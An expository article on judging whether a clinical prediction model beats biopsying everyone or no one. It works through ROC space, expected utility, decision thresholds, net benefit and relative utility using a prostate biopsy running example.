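# When a clinical prediction model is better than treating everyone or no one: expected utility in ROC space, AUROC, AUPRC and calibration

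## The clinical decision and the two rules that need no model

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's probability of having a condition now or developing it later. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: a regression model that predicts which patients will need a permanent stoma after surgery for colon cancer, and a deep-learning model that estimates the chance of atrial fibrillation from an electrocardiogram recorded during a normal heart rhythm. Doctors use such estimates to decide who gets a treatment, a further test or a referral.

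Prostate biopsy is a typical decision of this sort. Doctors generally advise a biopsy when a screening blood test shows a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Only a small proportion of men with a raised level have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*). The others undergo an invasive procedure that does them little good. A needle inserted through the rectal wall can carry gut bacteria into the prostate and the bloodstream, while inserting it through the skin of the perineum causes far fewer infections but more discomfort (Latcu, Petrica and colleagues, 2026, *Transperineal Versus Transrectal Prostate Biopsy in the MRI-Targeted Era*).

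A urology department could decide whom to biopsy without a model. It could biopsy every man with a raised PSA, which Vickers and colleagues describe as the usual practice. Or it could biopsy no one, as is routine for men with a low PSA, although some of them have high-grade cancer. These policies are the two trivial classifiers, the always-positive rule ("treat all") and the always-negative rule ("treat none"), and both ignore all patient data. "Treat" here means any action that a high risk might prompt, including a test or closer monitoring.

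A hospital considering a model therefore has to ask whether it leads to better decisions than either rule. Steyerberg (2019), in *Evaluation of Clinical Usefulness*, uses the term "clinical usefulness" only for models that sort patients better than the policy a hospital would follow without them.

Published models can fail this comparison. In *External Validation of MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators*, Grießner, Luck and colleagues (2026) applied the Radtke and Alberts calculators to 97 men in Salzburg who had an MRI scan and then a first biopsy. Of these men, 34 had clinically significant cancer. With biopsy advised at an estimated risk of 12% or more, the Radtke calculator flagged all 97 men, so following it would have meant biopsying everyone. The Alberts calculator left 42 men unflagged, seven of whom had cancer. When the researchers weighed missed cancers against avoided biopsies,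 it did slightly worse than biopsying everyone, but the sample is small and the confidence interval includes no difference. In a larger group of 144 men, the Radtke calculator did not flag everyone at the same cut-off. It left three men unflagged, one of whom had cancer.

### A running example

Suppose that 1,000 patients face the biopsy decision and 100 of them have high-grade cancer. The prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the event of interest, is then 10%. The numbers are invented, though Vickers and colleagues use the same prevalence in their hypothetical biopsy study.

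A model gives each patient a risk score, in this case an estimated probability of cancer. The department chooses a cut-off and biopsies the patients who score at or above it. Crossing the model's classifications with the true outcomes gives a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 270 false positives | 350 | 22.9% |
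| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 630 true negatives | 650 | 3.1% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The columns give two rates. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 80/100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the event whom it flags, here 270/900, or 30%. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, or 70%.

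The rates calculated along the rows are the ones a doctor would want after seeing a patient's result. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the event rate among flagged patients (80/350, or 22.9%). The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event (630/650, or 96.9%). Its complement, 1 − NPV, is the event rate among unflagged patients (20/650, or 3.1%). Van Calster and colleagues consider the row rates more clinically relevant because sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which is unknown at the time of prediction.

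The model differs from treating no one only in what happens to the 350 flagged patients, and from treating everyone only in what happens to the 650 unflagged patients. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) uses this to show that a model is better than treating no one when the event rate among flagged patients is high enough to justify treating them, and better than treating everyone when the event rate among unflagged patients is low enough to justify leaving them untreated.

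The PPV and the proportion of unflagged patients who have cancer both change with prevalence, even if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay fixed. In a clinic where half of the patients had cancer, a model with the same 80% sensitivity and 30% false positive rate would have a PPV of 73%, and 22% of the patients it left unflagged would have cancer.

### The ROC plot

A cut-off turns a risk score into a yes-or-no classifier with one false positive rate and one sensitivity. That pair is the classifier's operating point. Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) space is a square with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. The running example is at (0.30, 0.80). Lowering the cut-off flags more patients, which raises both the false positive rate and sensitivity and so moves the point up and to the right. The ROC curve shows the operating points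 for all possible cut-offs.

The trivial classifiers sit at two corners of ROC space, which Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes as the strategies of never alarming, at (0, 0), and always alarming, at (1, 1). Every ROC curve ends at these corners, because a cut-off above all the scores flags no one and a cut-off below all of them flags everyone. For example, the Radtke calculator's lowest estimate among the 97 men in Salzburg was 13%, so a cut-off of 12% put it at (1, 1).

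The diagonal between the corners represents random flagging. If the department ignored the scores and picked 35% of its patients by lottery, it would expect to flag 35 of the 100 patients with cancer and 315 of the 900 without, which is the point (0.35, 0.35). As the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, choosing at random between two classifiers gives a third, and the diagonal contains every result the department can get by mixing "treat all" with "treat none" in this way. The model in the running example also flags 350 patients, but 80 of them have cancer, compared with about 35 under the lottery.

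A model above the diagonal does not necessarily beat both corners. One point in ROC space is clearly better than another only if it is better on sensitivity or false positive rate and no worse on the other. The point (0.30, 0.80) is not clearly better than either corner, because treating no one produces no false positives and treating everyone misses no cancers. An imperfect model almost always does worse than each rule on one of these two errors, and the plot does not show how much those losses matter.

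### AUROC, AUPRC and calibration

An operating point describes a model at a single cut-off. Three other terms describe its risk scores more broadly.

The AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The running example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the patient with cancer had the higher score in 72,000 of them, counting each tie as half a pair. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

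The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) across all cut-offs. The running example is the point on this curve with recall 0.80 and precision 0.229. Researchers often approximate the area by average precision. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives its value for a random test (the prevalence, here 0.10) and for a perfect test (1).

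Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the event. Neither calculator was well calibrated in Salzburg, where Grießner and colleagues found an average predicted risk of 48% for Radtke and 18% for Alberts, while 35% of the men had cancer.

### Why accuracy is no guide

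Accuracy, the share of patients whom a classifier labels correctly, is a poor way to compare a model with the trivial classifiers because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equal errors. In the running example, the model labels 80 + 630 = 710 patients correctly, an accuracy of 71%. Never flagging anyone labels all 900 patients without cancer correctly, an accuracy of 90%. If the department chose by accuracy, it would discard the model and stop doing biopsies.

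This effect grows stronger as the event becomes rarer. Provost and Fawcett consider a population in which one class outnumbers the other by 999 to 1, where always predicting the common class is 99.9% accurate. The model and the treat-none rule classify every unflagged patient the same way. Among flagged patients, the model is correct for the true positives and the treat-none rule is correct for the false positives. The model is therefore more accurate only if true positives outnumber false positives, which means a PPV above 50%. Few doctors would require the probability of high-grade cancer to exceed 50% before ordering a biopsy.

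The hypothetical study by Vickers and colleagues also includes a simple yes-or-no test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Applied to the same 1,000 patients, it gives the second row below:

| Policy | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Unneeded biopsies | Accuracy | Point in ROC space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | (0, 0) |
| Yes-or-no test from Vickers and colleagues | 40 | 60 | 90 | 85% | (0.10, 0.40) |
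| Running example | 80 | 20 | 270 | 71% | (0.30, 0.80) |
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | (1, 1) |

Accuracy falls with every additional cancer found because it gives both kinds of error the same weight, so one missed cancer counts as much as one unneeded biopsy. Provost and Fawcett doubt that the two errors are equally bad in any real domain. They give the example of mushroom picking, where taking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse.

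Accuracy can mislead at higher prevalences too. Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, an accuracy of 79%. Its probabilities were too low for this population, so the researchers corrected them. Sensitivity at the 10% cut-off rose, but more women with benign tumours also crossed the cut-off, and accuracy fell even though the probabilities had improved.

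### Which rule is harder to beat

The relative weights of the two kinds of error determine which trivial classifier a model has to beat. In the running example, biopsying everyone instead of no one finds 100 cancers but leads to 900 unneeded biopsies, or nine for each cancer. If a department would accept more than nine unneeded biopsies to find one cancer, "treat all" is the better rule and the one a model has to beat. If it would accept fewer than nine, the model has to beat "treat none".

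The number of biopsies considered acceptable to find one high-grade cancer varies among patients and doctors. Vickers and colleagues describe a younger man with school-age children who is "worried about disease" and wants any lethal cancer found early, and another patient who dislikes invasive procedures and is "worried about biopsy". They express such preferences as a decision threshold, the probability of disease at which acting and not acting are equally good. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10% and regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

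Which of the two rules is better also depends on prevalence. In Salzburg, 34 men had cancer and 63 did not, so biopsying everyone meant fewer than two unneeded biopsies per cancer found. Almost anyone who takes the disease seriously would prefer that to biopsying no one, so a model used in that clinic should be compared with "treat all".

In the running example, the best choice depends on how many unneeded biopsies finding one cancer is worth. Compared with biopsying everyone, the model spares 630 patients an unneeded biopsy but misses 20 cancers. Compared with biopsying no one, it finds 80 cancers but causes 270 unneeded biopsies. If one cancer is worth nine unneeded biopsies, the model is better than either rule, because the 20 missed cancers count as 180 unneeded biopsies, fewer than the 630 avoided, and the 80 cancers found count as 720, more than the 270 caused. At forty to one, the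 missed cancers count as 800 unneeded biopsies, so the department should biopsy everyone. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of about 2.4%, which Vickers and colleagues consider doubtful for prostate biopsy but plausible for skin biopsy, which is much less risky. At two to one, the 80 cancers found count as only 160 unneeded biopsies, fewer than the 270 caused, so the department should biopsy no one.

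## Where in ROC space a classifier is worth using

Trading missed cancers against unneeded biopsies at a fixed rate informally calculates expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value weighted by how often it occurs. The full calculation shows exactly where in ROC space a classifier is better than both trivial classifiers.

### Expected utility

Deciding whether to act on a condition that is either present or absent has four possible outcomes. Let U_TP be the utility of acting on a patient with the condition and U_FN the utility of not acting on one. Let U_FP be the utility of acting on a patient without the condition and U_TN the utility of not acting on one. Utility could be measured in months of life, money or quality of life. Each utility is an average over what happens afterwards, so U_FP for a biopsy includes both patients who get an infection and patients who do not.

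Multiplying each utility by the share of patients who have that outcome gives the expected utility per patient:

EU = π × TPR × U_TP + π × (1 − TPR) × U_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × U_FP + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR) × U_TN

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana argue in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2022) that a sum of this form is the only acceptable measure for comparing classifiers on a given problem. They imagine a hospital that has to distinguish two equally common types of tumour. Patients with the first type live another 500 months with the right treatment and die at once with the wrong one. Patients with the second type live 350 months with the right treatment and 300 with the wrong one. Classifier A is correct for 62% of patients and classifier B for 75%, but patients live an average of 338.5 months with A and only 331.5 with B, because B makes the fatal mistake in 18% of patients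 and A in 15%.

On these figures, however, the hospital should use neither classifier. If it gave every patient the treatment for the first type, half would live 500 months and half 300, an average of 400.

### The decision threshold

Comparing policies does not require all four utilities. What matters is the benefit of acting on a patient with the event, B = U_TP − U_FN, and the harm of acting on a patient without it, H = U_TN − U_FP. Both are positive in any decision worth modelling, since otherwise the same action would be best for everyone. Substituting them into the formula gives:

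EU = [π × U_FN + (1 − π) × U_TN] + π × B × TPR − (1 − π) × H × FPR

The part in square brackets is the expected utility of treating no one, which does not depend on the classifier. The rest is the classifier's gain over treating no one. For treating everyone, where TPR and FPR are both 1, that gain is πB − (1 − π)H.

The same two quantities determine what to do for a single patient. If the patient's probability of having the event is p, acting instead of not acting changes expected utility by pB − (1 − p)H. This is zero when p equals

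t = H/(H + B)

which is the decision threshold. Above it, acting is better. Rearranging gives t/(1 − t) = H/B, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give an example in which correctly classifying a patient with the event is worth 4, correctly classifying one without it is worth 1, and errors are worth 0. Then B = 4, H = 1 and t = 20%. In the tumour example, if "acting" means giving the treatment for the first type, B is 500 months, H is 50 months and t is about 9%.

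Most of this theory is decades old. In *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, Peirce (1884) valued tornado forecasts by the profit from correct warnings minus the loss from false alarms. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the decision threshold into clinical medicine in the 1970s. In 1978 Charles Metz used prevalence and the harm from each type of error to find the best operating point on an ROC curve, and Provost and Fawcett later extended the method to compare many classifiers.

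### Iso-utility lines

Moving from one operating point to another leaves expected utility unchanged if the benefit from extra true positives equals the harm from extra false positives, that is, if πB × (change in TPR) = (1 − π)H × (change in FPR). All points with the same expected utility therefore lie on a straight line, an iso-utility line, with slope

m = [(1 − π)/π] × [t/(1 − t)]

The slope of an iso-utility line is the number of percentage points of sensitivity a classifier must gain to offset a rise of one percentage point in its false positive rate. It equals the odds of the decision threshold divided by the odds of the prevalence, so the lines are parallel for a given prevalence and threshold. Lines further up and to the left have higher expected utility.

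Provost and Fawcett calculate the slope of what they call "iso-performance lines" for a population with five negatives for every positive. The slope is 5 if the two errors are equally harmful, and 1/5 if a false negative is 25 times as harmful as a false positive. In the running example, there are nine patients without cancer for each patient with it, so the slope at a threshold t is m = 9 × t/(1 − t). A threshold of 10% gives a slope of 1, and a threshold of 20% gives 2.25.

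### The useful region

Two of these lines matter for the comparison with the trivial classifiers. The line through (0, 0) contains every point that is exactly as good as treating no one, and the line through (1, 1) contains every point that is exactly as good as treating everyone. A classifier beats treat-none if it lies above the first line:

TPR > m × FPR

It beats treat-all if it lies above the second:

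1 − TPR < m × (1 − FPR)

Because the lines are parallel, a classifier that lies above the higher one beats both rules, so the useful region is the part of ROC space above that line. When t is greater than π, m is greater than 1, so treat-none is the better trivial classifier and the line through (0, 0) is higher. When t is less than π, treat-all is better and the line through (1, 1) is higher. When t equals π, the two rules are equally good and both lines coincide with the diagonal.

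The table applies this to the running example, where sensitivity is 80%.

| Decision threshold | Slope m | Better trivial classifier | Sensitivity needed at a 30% false positive rate | Is the model useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.225 | Treat all | 84% | No |
| 5% | 0.47 | Treat all | 67% | Yes |
| 10% | 1 | Equal | 30% | Yes |
| 20% | 2.25 | Treat none | 67.5% | Yes |
| 33.3% | 4.5 | Treat none | Over 100% | No |

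The last row is for a department that would do at most two unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. For that department, a classifier that flags 30% of the men without cancer is not worth using, even if it finds every cancer.

### Likelihood ratios and predictive values

Likelihood ratios express the two conditions more compactly. The positive likelihood ratio, LR+ = TPR/FPR, shows how much more often the classifier flags patients with the event than patients without it. The negative likelihood ratio, LR− = (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), makes the same comparison for patients whom it leaves unflagged. Dividing the first condition by FPR and the second by 1 − FPR gives:

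- The classifier beats treat-none if LR+ > m.
- The classifier beats treat-all if LR− < m.

On the ROC plot, LR+ is the slope of the line from (0, 0) to the operating point, and LR− is the slope of the line from the operating point to (1, 1). In the running example, LR+ is 0.80/0.30 = 2.67 and LR− is 0.20/0.70 = 0.29, so the model is useful for any m between 0.29 and 2.67.

Bayes' theorem turns these into conditions on event rates. The odds of the event among flagged patients equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by LR+:

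PPV/(1 − PPV) = [π/(1 − π)] × LR+

Among flagged patients, the odds of the event are PPV/(1 − PPV) = [π/(1 − π)] × LR+. By the definition of m, the odds at the threshold are t/(1 − t) = [π/(1 − π)] × m, so LR+ > m is equivalent to PPV > t. Among unflagged patients, the odds are (1 − NPV)/NPV = [π/(1 − π)] × LR−, so LR− < m is equivalent to 1 − NPV < t. The classifier is useful if the event rate is above the threshold among flagged patients and below it among unflagged patients.

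Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, the journal version of the paper cited earlier, states these conditions in terms of net benefit, which is the gain over treat-none measured in units of B. It also shows how the size of the gain depends on the event rates. If s is the share of patients flagged, then in the notation used here:

- Gain over treat-none = (B + H) × s × (PPV − t)
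- Gain over treat-all = (B + H) × (1 − s) × [t − (1 − NPV)]

Each gain is the size of a group multiplied by the distance between its event rate and the threshold. In the running example, the threshold is 10%. The flagged group contains 35% of patients and has an event rate 12.9 points above the threshold. The unflagged group contains the other 65% and has an event rate 6.9 points below it. Both products are 0.045 because the two trivial classifiers are equally good in this example.

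A PPV above the threshold does not show that a model is better than treating everyone. At a threshold of 2.4%, the running example's PPV of 22.9% is more than nine times the threshold, but the model is still worse than biopsying everyone because 3.1% of the unflagged patients have cancer, which is also above the threshold.

Hoessly gives a similar case from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill patients in hospital. A model that used only age and mean arterial pressure did not beat treat-all at thresholds between about 10% and 23%, because patients with predicted risks below each of those thresholds had an event rate above it. The model beat treat-none up to a threshold of about 62.5%, beyond which it flagged no one.

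Both classifiers in the tumour example fail the test in the same way. Among patients whom classifier A does not assign to treatment for the first tumour type, 36% have that type. For classifier B the figure is 30%. Both are far above the 9% threshold.

### The useful interval

So far the threshold has been given and the question has been which classifiers are useful. For a fixed operating point the conditions can be read the other way round, as a range of thresholds:

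1 − NPV < t < PPV

This is the classifier's useful interval, which in the running example is 3.1% to 22.9%. The model is worth using if the maximum number of unneeded biopsies a department would accept to find one cancer is between 3.4 (270/80) and 31.5 (630/20). This is why it did worse than treat-all at forty to one and worse than treat-none at two to one.

The yes-or-no test from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, is useful at thresholds from 6.9% to 30.8% at the same prevalence. It suits departments that are more reluctant to do biopsies. In Salzburg, the lower end of the Alberts calculator's useful range was 16.7% (7/42), above the 12% threshold, so it did slightly worse than biopsying everyone.

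Every operating point above the diagonal has a useful interval. Above the diagonal, TPR is greater than FPR, so LR+ is greater than 1 and LR− is less than 1. By Bayes' theorem, PPV is then above the prevalence and 1 − NPV is below it. The interval from 1 − NPV to PPV therefore always includes the prevalence, so any such classifier is useful to a doctor whose threshold equals the prevalence.

There may be no doctor whose treatment threshold falls in the range where the model is useful. Suppose a clinic has a prevalence of 2% and the model still has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 16 with the event and 294 without, a PPV of 5.2%. Of the 690 unflagged patients, four (0.6%) would have the event. If every plausible threshold for the treatment lies between 10% and 30%, and so above the PPV, the model is of no use in that clinic, although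 its position in ROC space is the same as before.

### How large the useful region is

The useful region is always a triangle with one corner at (0, 1), the point of perfect classification. When m is greater than 1, its lower edge is the line from (0, 0), which reaches the top of the square at a false positive rate of 1/m. The triangle has height 1 and base 1/m, so its area is 1/(2m). When m is less than 1, the lower edge is the line from (1, 1), which meets the left side of the square at a sensitivity of 1 − m. That triangle has base 1 and height m, and an area of m/2. Both cases fit one formula:

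Area of the useful region = ½ × min(m, 1/m)

The useful region covers at most half of the ROC square, and it does so only when m = 1, that is, when the threshold equals the prevalence. Every classifier above the diagonal is useful only in that case. With a prevalence of 2% and a threshold of 20%, m = 49 × 0.25 = 12.25 and the useful region is about 4% of the square. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% would then be useful only if its false positive rate were below 6.5%.

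Ratigan and Cowen (2025), in *The VOROS*, calculate how much of ROC space is worse than the better trivial classifier. This area depends on what fraction of the total cost would come from false positives if a classifier got every patient wrong. Averaged evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1, about 81% of ROC space is worse than the better trivial classifier. For fractions up to a quarter, the average is more than 92%. They conclude that more unbalanced problems leave less room for improvement.

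This imbalance is between the total harm that false positives and false negatives could do, so a rare event alone does not create it. With a prevalence of 2% and a threshold of 2%, there are 49 times as many possible false positives as possible false negatives, but each does one forty-ninth of the harm, so the useful region is again half of the square. The region's area is not the probability that a model will be useful, because developers do not pick operating points at random. A very accurate model can fall inside even a small region.

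### Choosing a cut-off on the ROC curve

A model that produces risk scores can operate at any point on its ROC curve. The best point for a given m lies on the highest iso-utility line that the curve reaches. On a smooth curve, that line is a tangent with slope m.

Suppose that the model in the running example has two other possible cut-offs. A strict one flags 50 of the 100 patients with cancer and 90 of the 900 without. A lenient one flags 96 and 540. The table shows when each choice is best:

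| Cut-off | Operating point | True positives | False positives | Best for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Above 35.7% |
| Strict | (0.10, 0.50) | 50 | 90 | 14.3% to 35.7% |
| Original | (0.30, 0.80) | 80 | 270 | 5.6% to 14.3% |
| Lenient | (0.60, 0.96) | 96 | 540 | 1.1% to 5.6% |
| Flag everyone | (1, 1) | 100 | 900 | Below 1.1% |

The boundaries are the event rates of the patients between neighbouring cut-offs. Moving from the strict to the original cut-off flags 210 more patients, of whom 30 (14.3%) have cancer. If the threshold is lower than 14.3%, the department should biopsy them too. Lowering the cut-off further is worthwhile as long as the patients it adds have an event rate above the threshold.

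The original cut-off beats both trivial classifiers for thresholds from 3.1% to 22.9%, but it is the best choice in less than half of that range. With all three cut-offs available, the model is useful for thresholds from 1.1% to 35.7%. The lower limit is the lowest event rate among unflagged patients at any of the cut-offs, and the upper limit is the highest PPV. The department that counts finding one cancer as equal to avoiding two unneeded biopsies had no use for the model before, but it should now use the strict cut-off. That cut-off finds 50 cancers, which the department counts as equal to avoiding 100 unneeded biopsies, and it causes only 90.

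Some points on an ROC curve are never the best choice. For example, another cut-off at (0.20, 0.60) would lie below the straight line between the strict and original points, which passes through (0.20, 0.65). Whatever the slope m, at least one of those two points would have a higher expected utility. Provost and Fawcett find the points that can be best by drawing the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the available points, including (0, 0) and (1, 1). They prove that for any costs and any prevalence, some corner of the hull's upper boundary has the lowest expected cost.

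No classifier has a higher expected utility than every point on the upper boundary of the hull. The hull contains all of the classifiers, so each one lies on or below that boundary. If a classifier lies below it, the iso-utility line through the classifier crosses the boundary at a point with the same expected utility. From any point on the boundary, following it in one direction or the other leads to a corner that is at least as good.

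A model whose cut-off is optimal for m is therefore at least as good as flagging no one or flagging everyone, because both are among the available cut-offs. If the highest iso-utility line touches the hull only at (0, 0) or (1, 1), the best policy is to flag no one or everyone, respectively, and the model adds nothing.

This guarantee depends on knowing the true rates in the target population. A cut-off may look best in a small study by chance and then do worse than a trivial classifier in new patients. The guarantee does not apply to a cut-off taken from another hospital or chosen for a different treatment.

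The usual practice is to set the cut-off equal to the decision threshold, but this works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Millard and colleagues simulate a model whose scores are not, in a population where 20% of patients have the event. The scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 for these patients and 0.4 for the others, and a standard deviation of 0.12 in both groups. Suppose the decision threshold is 30%, which makes m about 1.71. A cut-off of 0.30 would flag 99% of the patients with the event and 80% of those without it. To beat treat-none at that false positive rate, the model would need a sensitivity above 137%, which is impossible, so treating no one is better. A cut-off of about 0.54 on the same ROC curve would flag 69% and 12% of these groups, respectively, and any sensitivity above 21% would be enough to beat treat-none.

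### Chance as a baseline

A model can be above the diagonal of a ROC plot, and so contain some information, without being more useful than tossing a coin. The diagonal is usually shown as the line of chance, but it represents a special kind of chance, in which scores have the same distribution in patients with and without the event. *Bayesian ROC analysis toolkit*, by Mayr and Carrington, presents software that plots a different baseline, "binary chance", together with iso-performance lines. The argument for this baseline is that most people would think of chance in a yes-or-no decision as something more like a coin toss.

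If chance means a fair coin, which is at the point (0.5, 0.5), the baseline is the iso-utility line through that point. This line coincides with the diagonal when m = 1 and tilts away from it as costs or prevalence change, so Mayr and Carrington recommend that users of the software vary the costs to see the effect.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to treat has an expected utility halfway between those of treating everyone and treating no one, so the coin's line always lies midway between the two lines through the corners. Unless treating everyone and treating no one are equally good, the coin is worse than one of them, and a model can be better than the coin without being worth using. Any line through the centre cuts the square in half, so half of ROC space is always better than the coin, however small the region where a model is worth using becomes.

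In the clinic with 2% prevalence and a 20% threshold, the running example's operating point is far above the coin's line. It is still worse than treating no one, because its LR+ of 2.67 is below the required 12.25. The critics of the diagonal are right that some points above it are useless, but a hospital without a model has no reason to toss a coin when it can choose the better of the two trivial classifiers.

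## How much a model adds: net benefit, relative utility and cost curves

Two models can both lie in the useful region and differ greatly in how much good they do. The size of this gain matters when a hospital chooses between models, or when using one requires a scan or blood test that patients would not otherwise have. Researchers report the gain as net benefit, relative utility or expected cost. All three are expected utility in different units, and at a single threshold they rank operating points in the same order.

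### Net benefit

A classifier's gain in expected utility over treating no one is πB × TPR − (1 − π)H × FPR. Dividing this by B leaves only the ratio H/B, which equals t/(1 − t), so doctors need not put separate figures on B and H. The result is net benefit:

NB = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed this measure in *Decision curve analysis* so that researchers could judge a model's clinical consequences from the data they test it on. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive, so net benefit in the running example is (80 − 270/9)/1,000 = 0.050.

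In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who pays in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert one currency before subtracting costs from income. Similarly, multiplying false positives by t/(1 − t) converts them to the same units as true positives, so net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.050 is equivalent to finding 50 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies.

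Treating no one has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. Treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), which equals the prevalence when t is 0, falls to 0 when t equals the prevalence, and is negative above that. Perfect prediction has a net benefit of π at every threshold.

The same 2016 paper gives an example of a blood marker that finds most high-grade cancers but has a lower net benefit than biopsying everyone. Of 100 men with a raised PSA, 25 have high-grade cancer. The marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.164, against 0.167 for biopsying everyone. Using the marker spares 25 men an unneeded biopsy but misses three cancers, which at this threshold count as much as 27 unneeded biopsies.

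### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. To draw one, a researcher picks a threshold, flags every patient whose predicted risk is at or above it, counts the true and false positives, and calculates net benefit. The researcher then repeats these steps for other thresholds. Each threshold sets both the cut-off for flagging patients and the weight of a false positive. As the threshold rises, the operating point moves down and to the left along the ROC curve.

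A yes-or-no test has no cut-off to move, so only the weight changes. The second column of the table treats the running example as such a test, fixed at (0.30, 0.80). In the third column, the department can switch between this cut-off, the strict one at (0.10, 0.50) and the lenient one at (0.60, 0.96).

| Threshold | Fixed cut-off | Best of three cut-offs | Treat all | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
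| 2% | 0.074 | 0.085 (lenient) | 0.082 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.068 (lenient) | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.050 (original) | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.010 | 0.020 (strict) | −0.200 | 0 |

At a threshold of 2%, the model with a fixed cut-off is worse than treating everyone, and at 25% it is worse than treating no one, because both thresholds lie outside its useful interval. If the cut-off can be chosen, the model is better than both rules at all four thresholds.

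Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) show the same effect on real data in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. They fitted a model with six predictors, including age, sex and blood pressure, to data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. When the cut-off moved with the threshold, the model beat both trivial classifiers between about 15% and 50%. When they fixed the cut-off at 30.6%, the value that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, the decision curve became an arc that soon dropped below the trivial classifiers on either side of that value.

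To read a decision curve, a doctor finds the relevant threshold on the horizontal axis and chooses the policy with the highest net benefit there. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues suggest labelling the axes "preference" and "benefit" to make this easier. Only a limited range of thresholds is relevant to any one decision. In the 2016 paper's example, a urologist rules out thresholds below 5%, because biopsy itself causes infection in about 4% of men, and cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

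The width of the threshold range over which a model is better than treating everyone or no one can therefore be misleading. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008), Vickers, Cronin and colleagues present a biopsy model, fitted to data from 740 men, that is better than biopsying everyone or no one at thresholds from about 10% to about 90%. Most of these thresholds are irrelevant to the decision, and the authors suggest examining only 10% to 40%.

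The vertical gaps can also mislead, because their size depends on the unit. At a threshold of 5%, the running example's gain over treating everyone is only 0.013 true positives per patient. One true positive is worth 19 unneeded biopsies at that threshold, so the gain is equivalent to sparing 25 of every 100 men an unneeded biopsy without missing any cancer. Rousson and Zumbrunn plot the gain in this second unit, as the "net benefit for the untreated". At a threshold of 15%, their six-predictor model and a model with cholesterol alone looked almost the same on the usual plot but clearly different on this one.

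### Relative utility

The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, so a net benefit of 0.05 is close to perfect if 6% of patients have the event and poor if 50% do. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the prevalence, so a perfect model scores 1. Van Calster and colleagues note that this makes it easier to compare validation studies in different populations, but that decision scientists object to it because prevalence is an important part of clinical utility.

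Standardised net benefit still credits a model with gains that treating everyone would also achieve. Baker, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a measure that removes them in *Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction*. Relative utility is the model's gain over the better trivial classifier, divided by the gain that perfect prediction would bring:

RU = (NB − NB of the better trivial classifier)/(π − NB of the better trivial classifier)

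The formula takes a simple form on each side of the prevalence, as *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* sets out. In terms of the iso-utility slope m:

- If t ≥ π, RU = TPR − m × FPR.
- If t ≤ π, RU = (1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR)/m.

When the threshold equals the prevalence, m is 1 and both expressions reduce to the Youden index, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the height of the operating point above the diagonal of the ROC plot. In the running example it is 0.80 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.5, so at a threshold of 10% the model achieves half of the possible gain.

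For a fixed operating point, relative utility is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence, where it equals the Youden index. In the running example, it falls to 0.28 at a threshold of 5% and 0.125 at 20%, and it is negative at 2% and 25%. A researcher who reports only the Youden index is therefore reporting the model's relative utility at its most favorable threshold.

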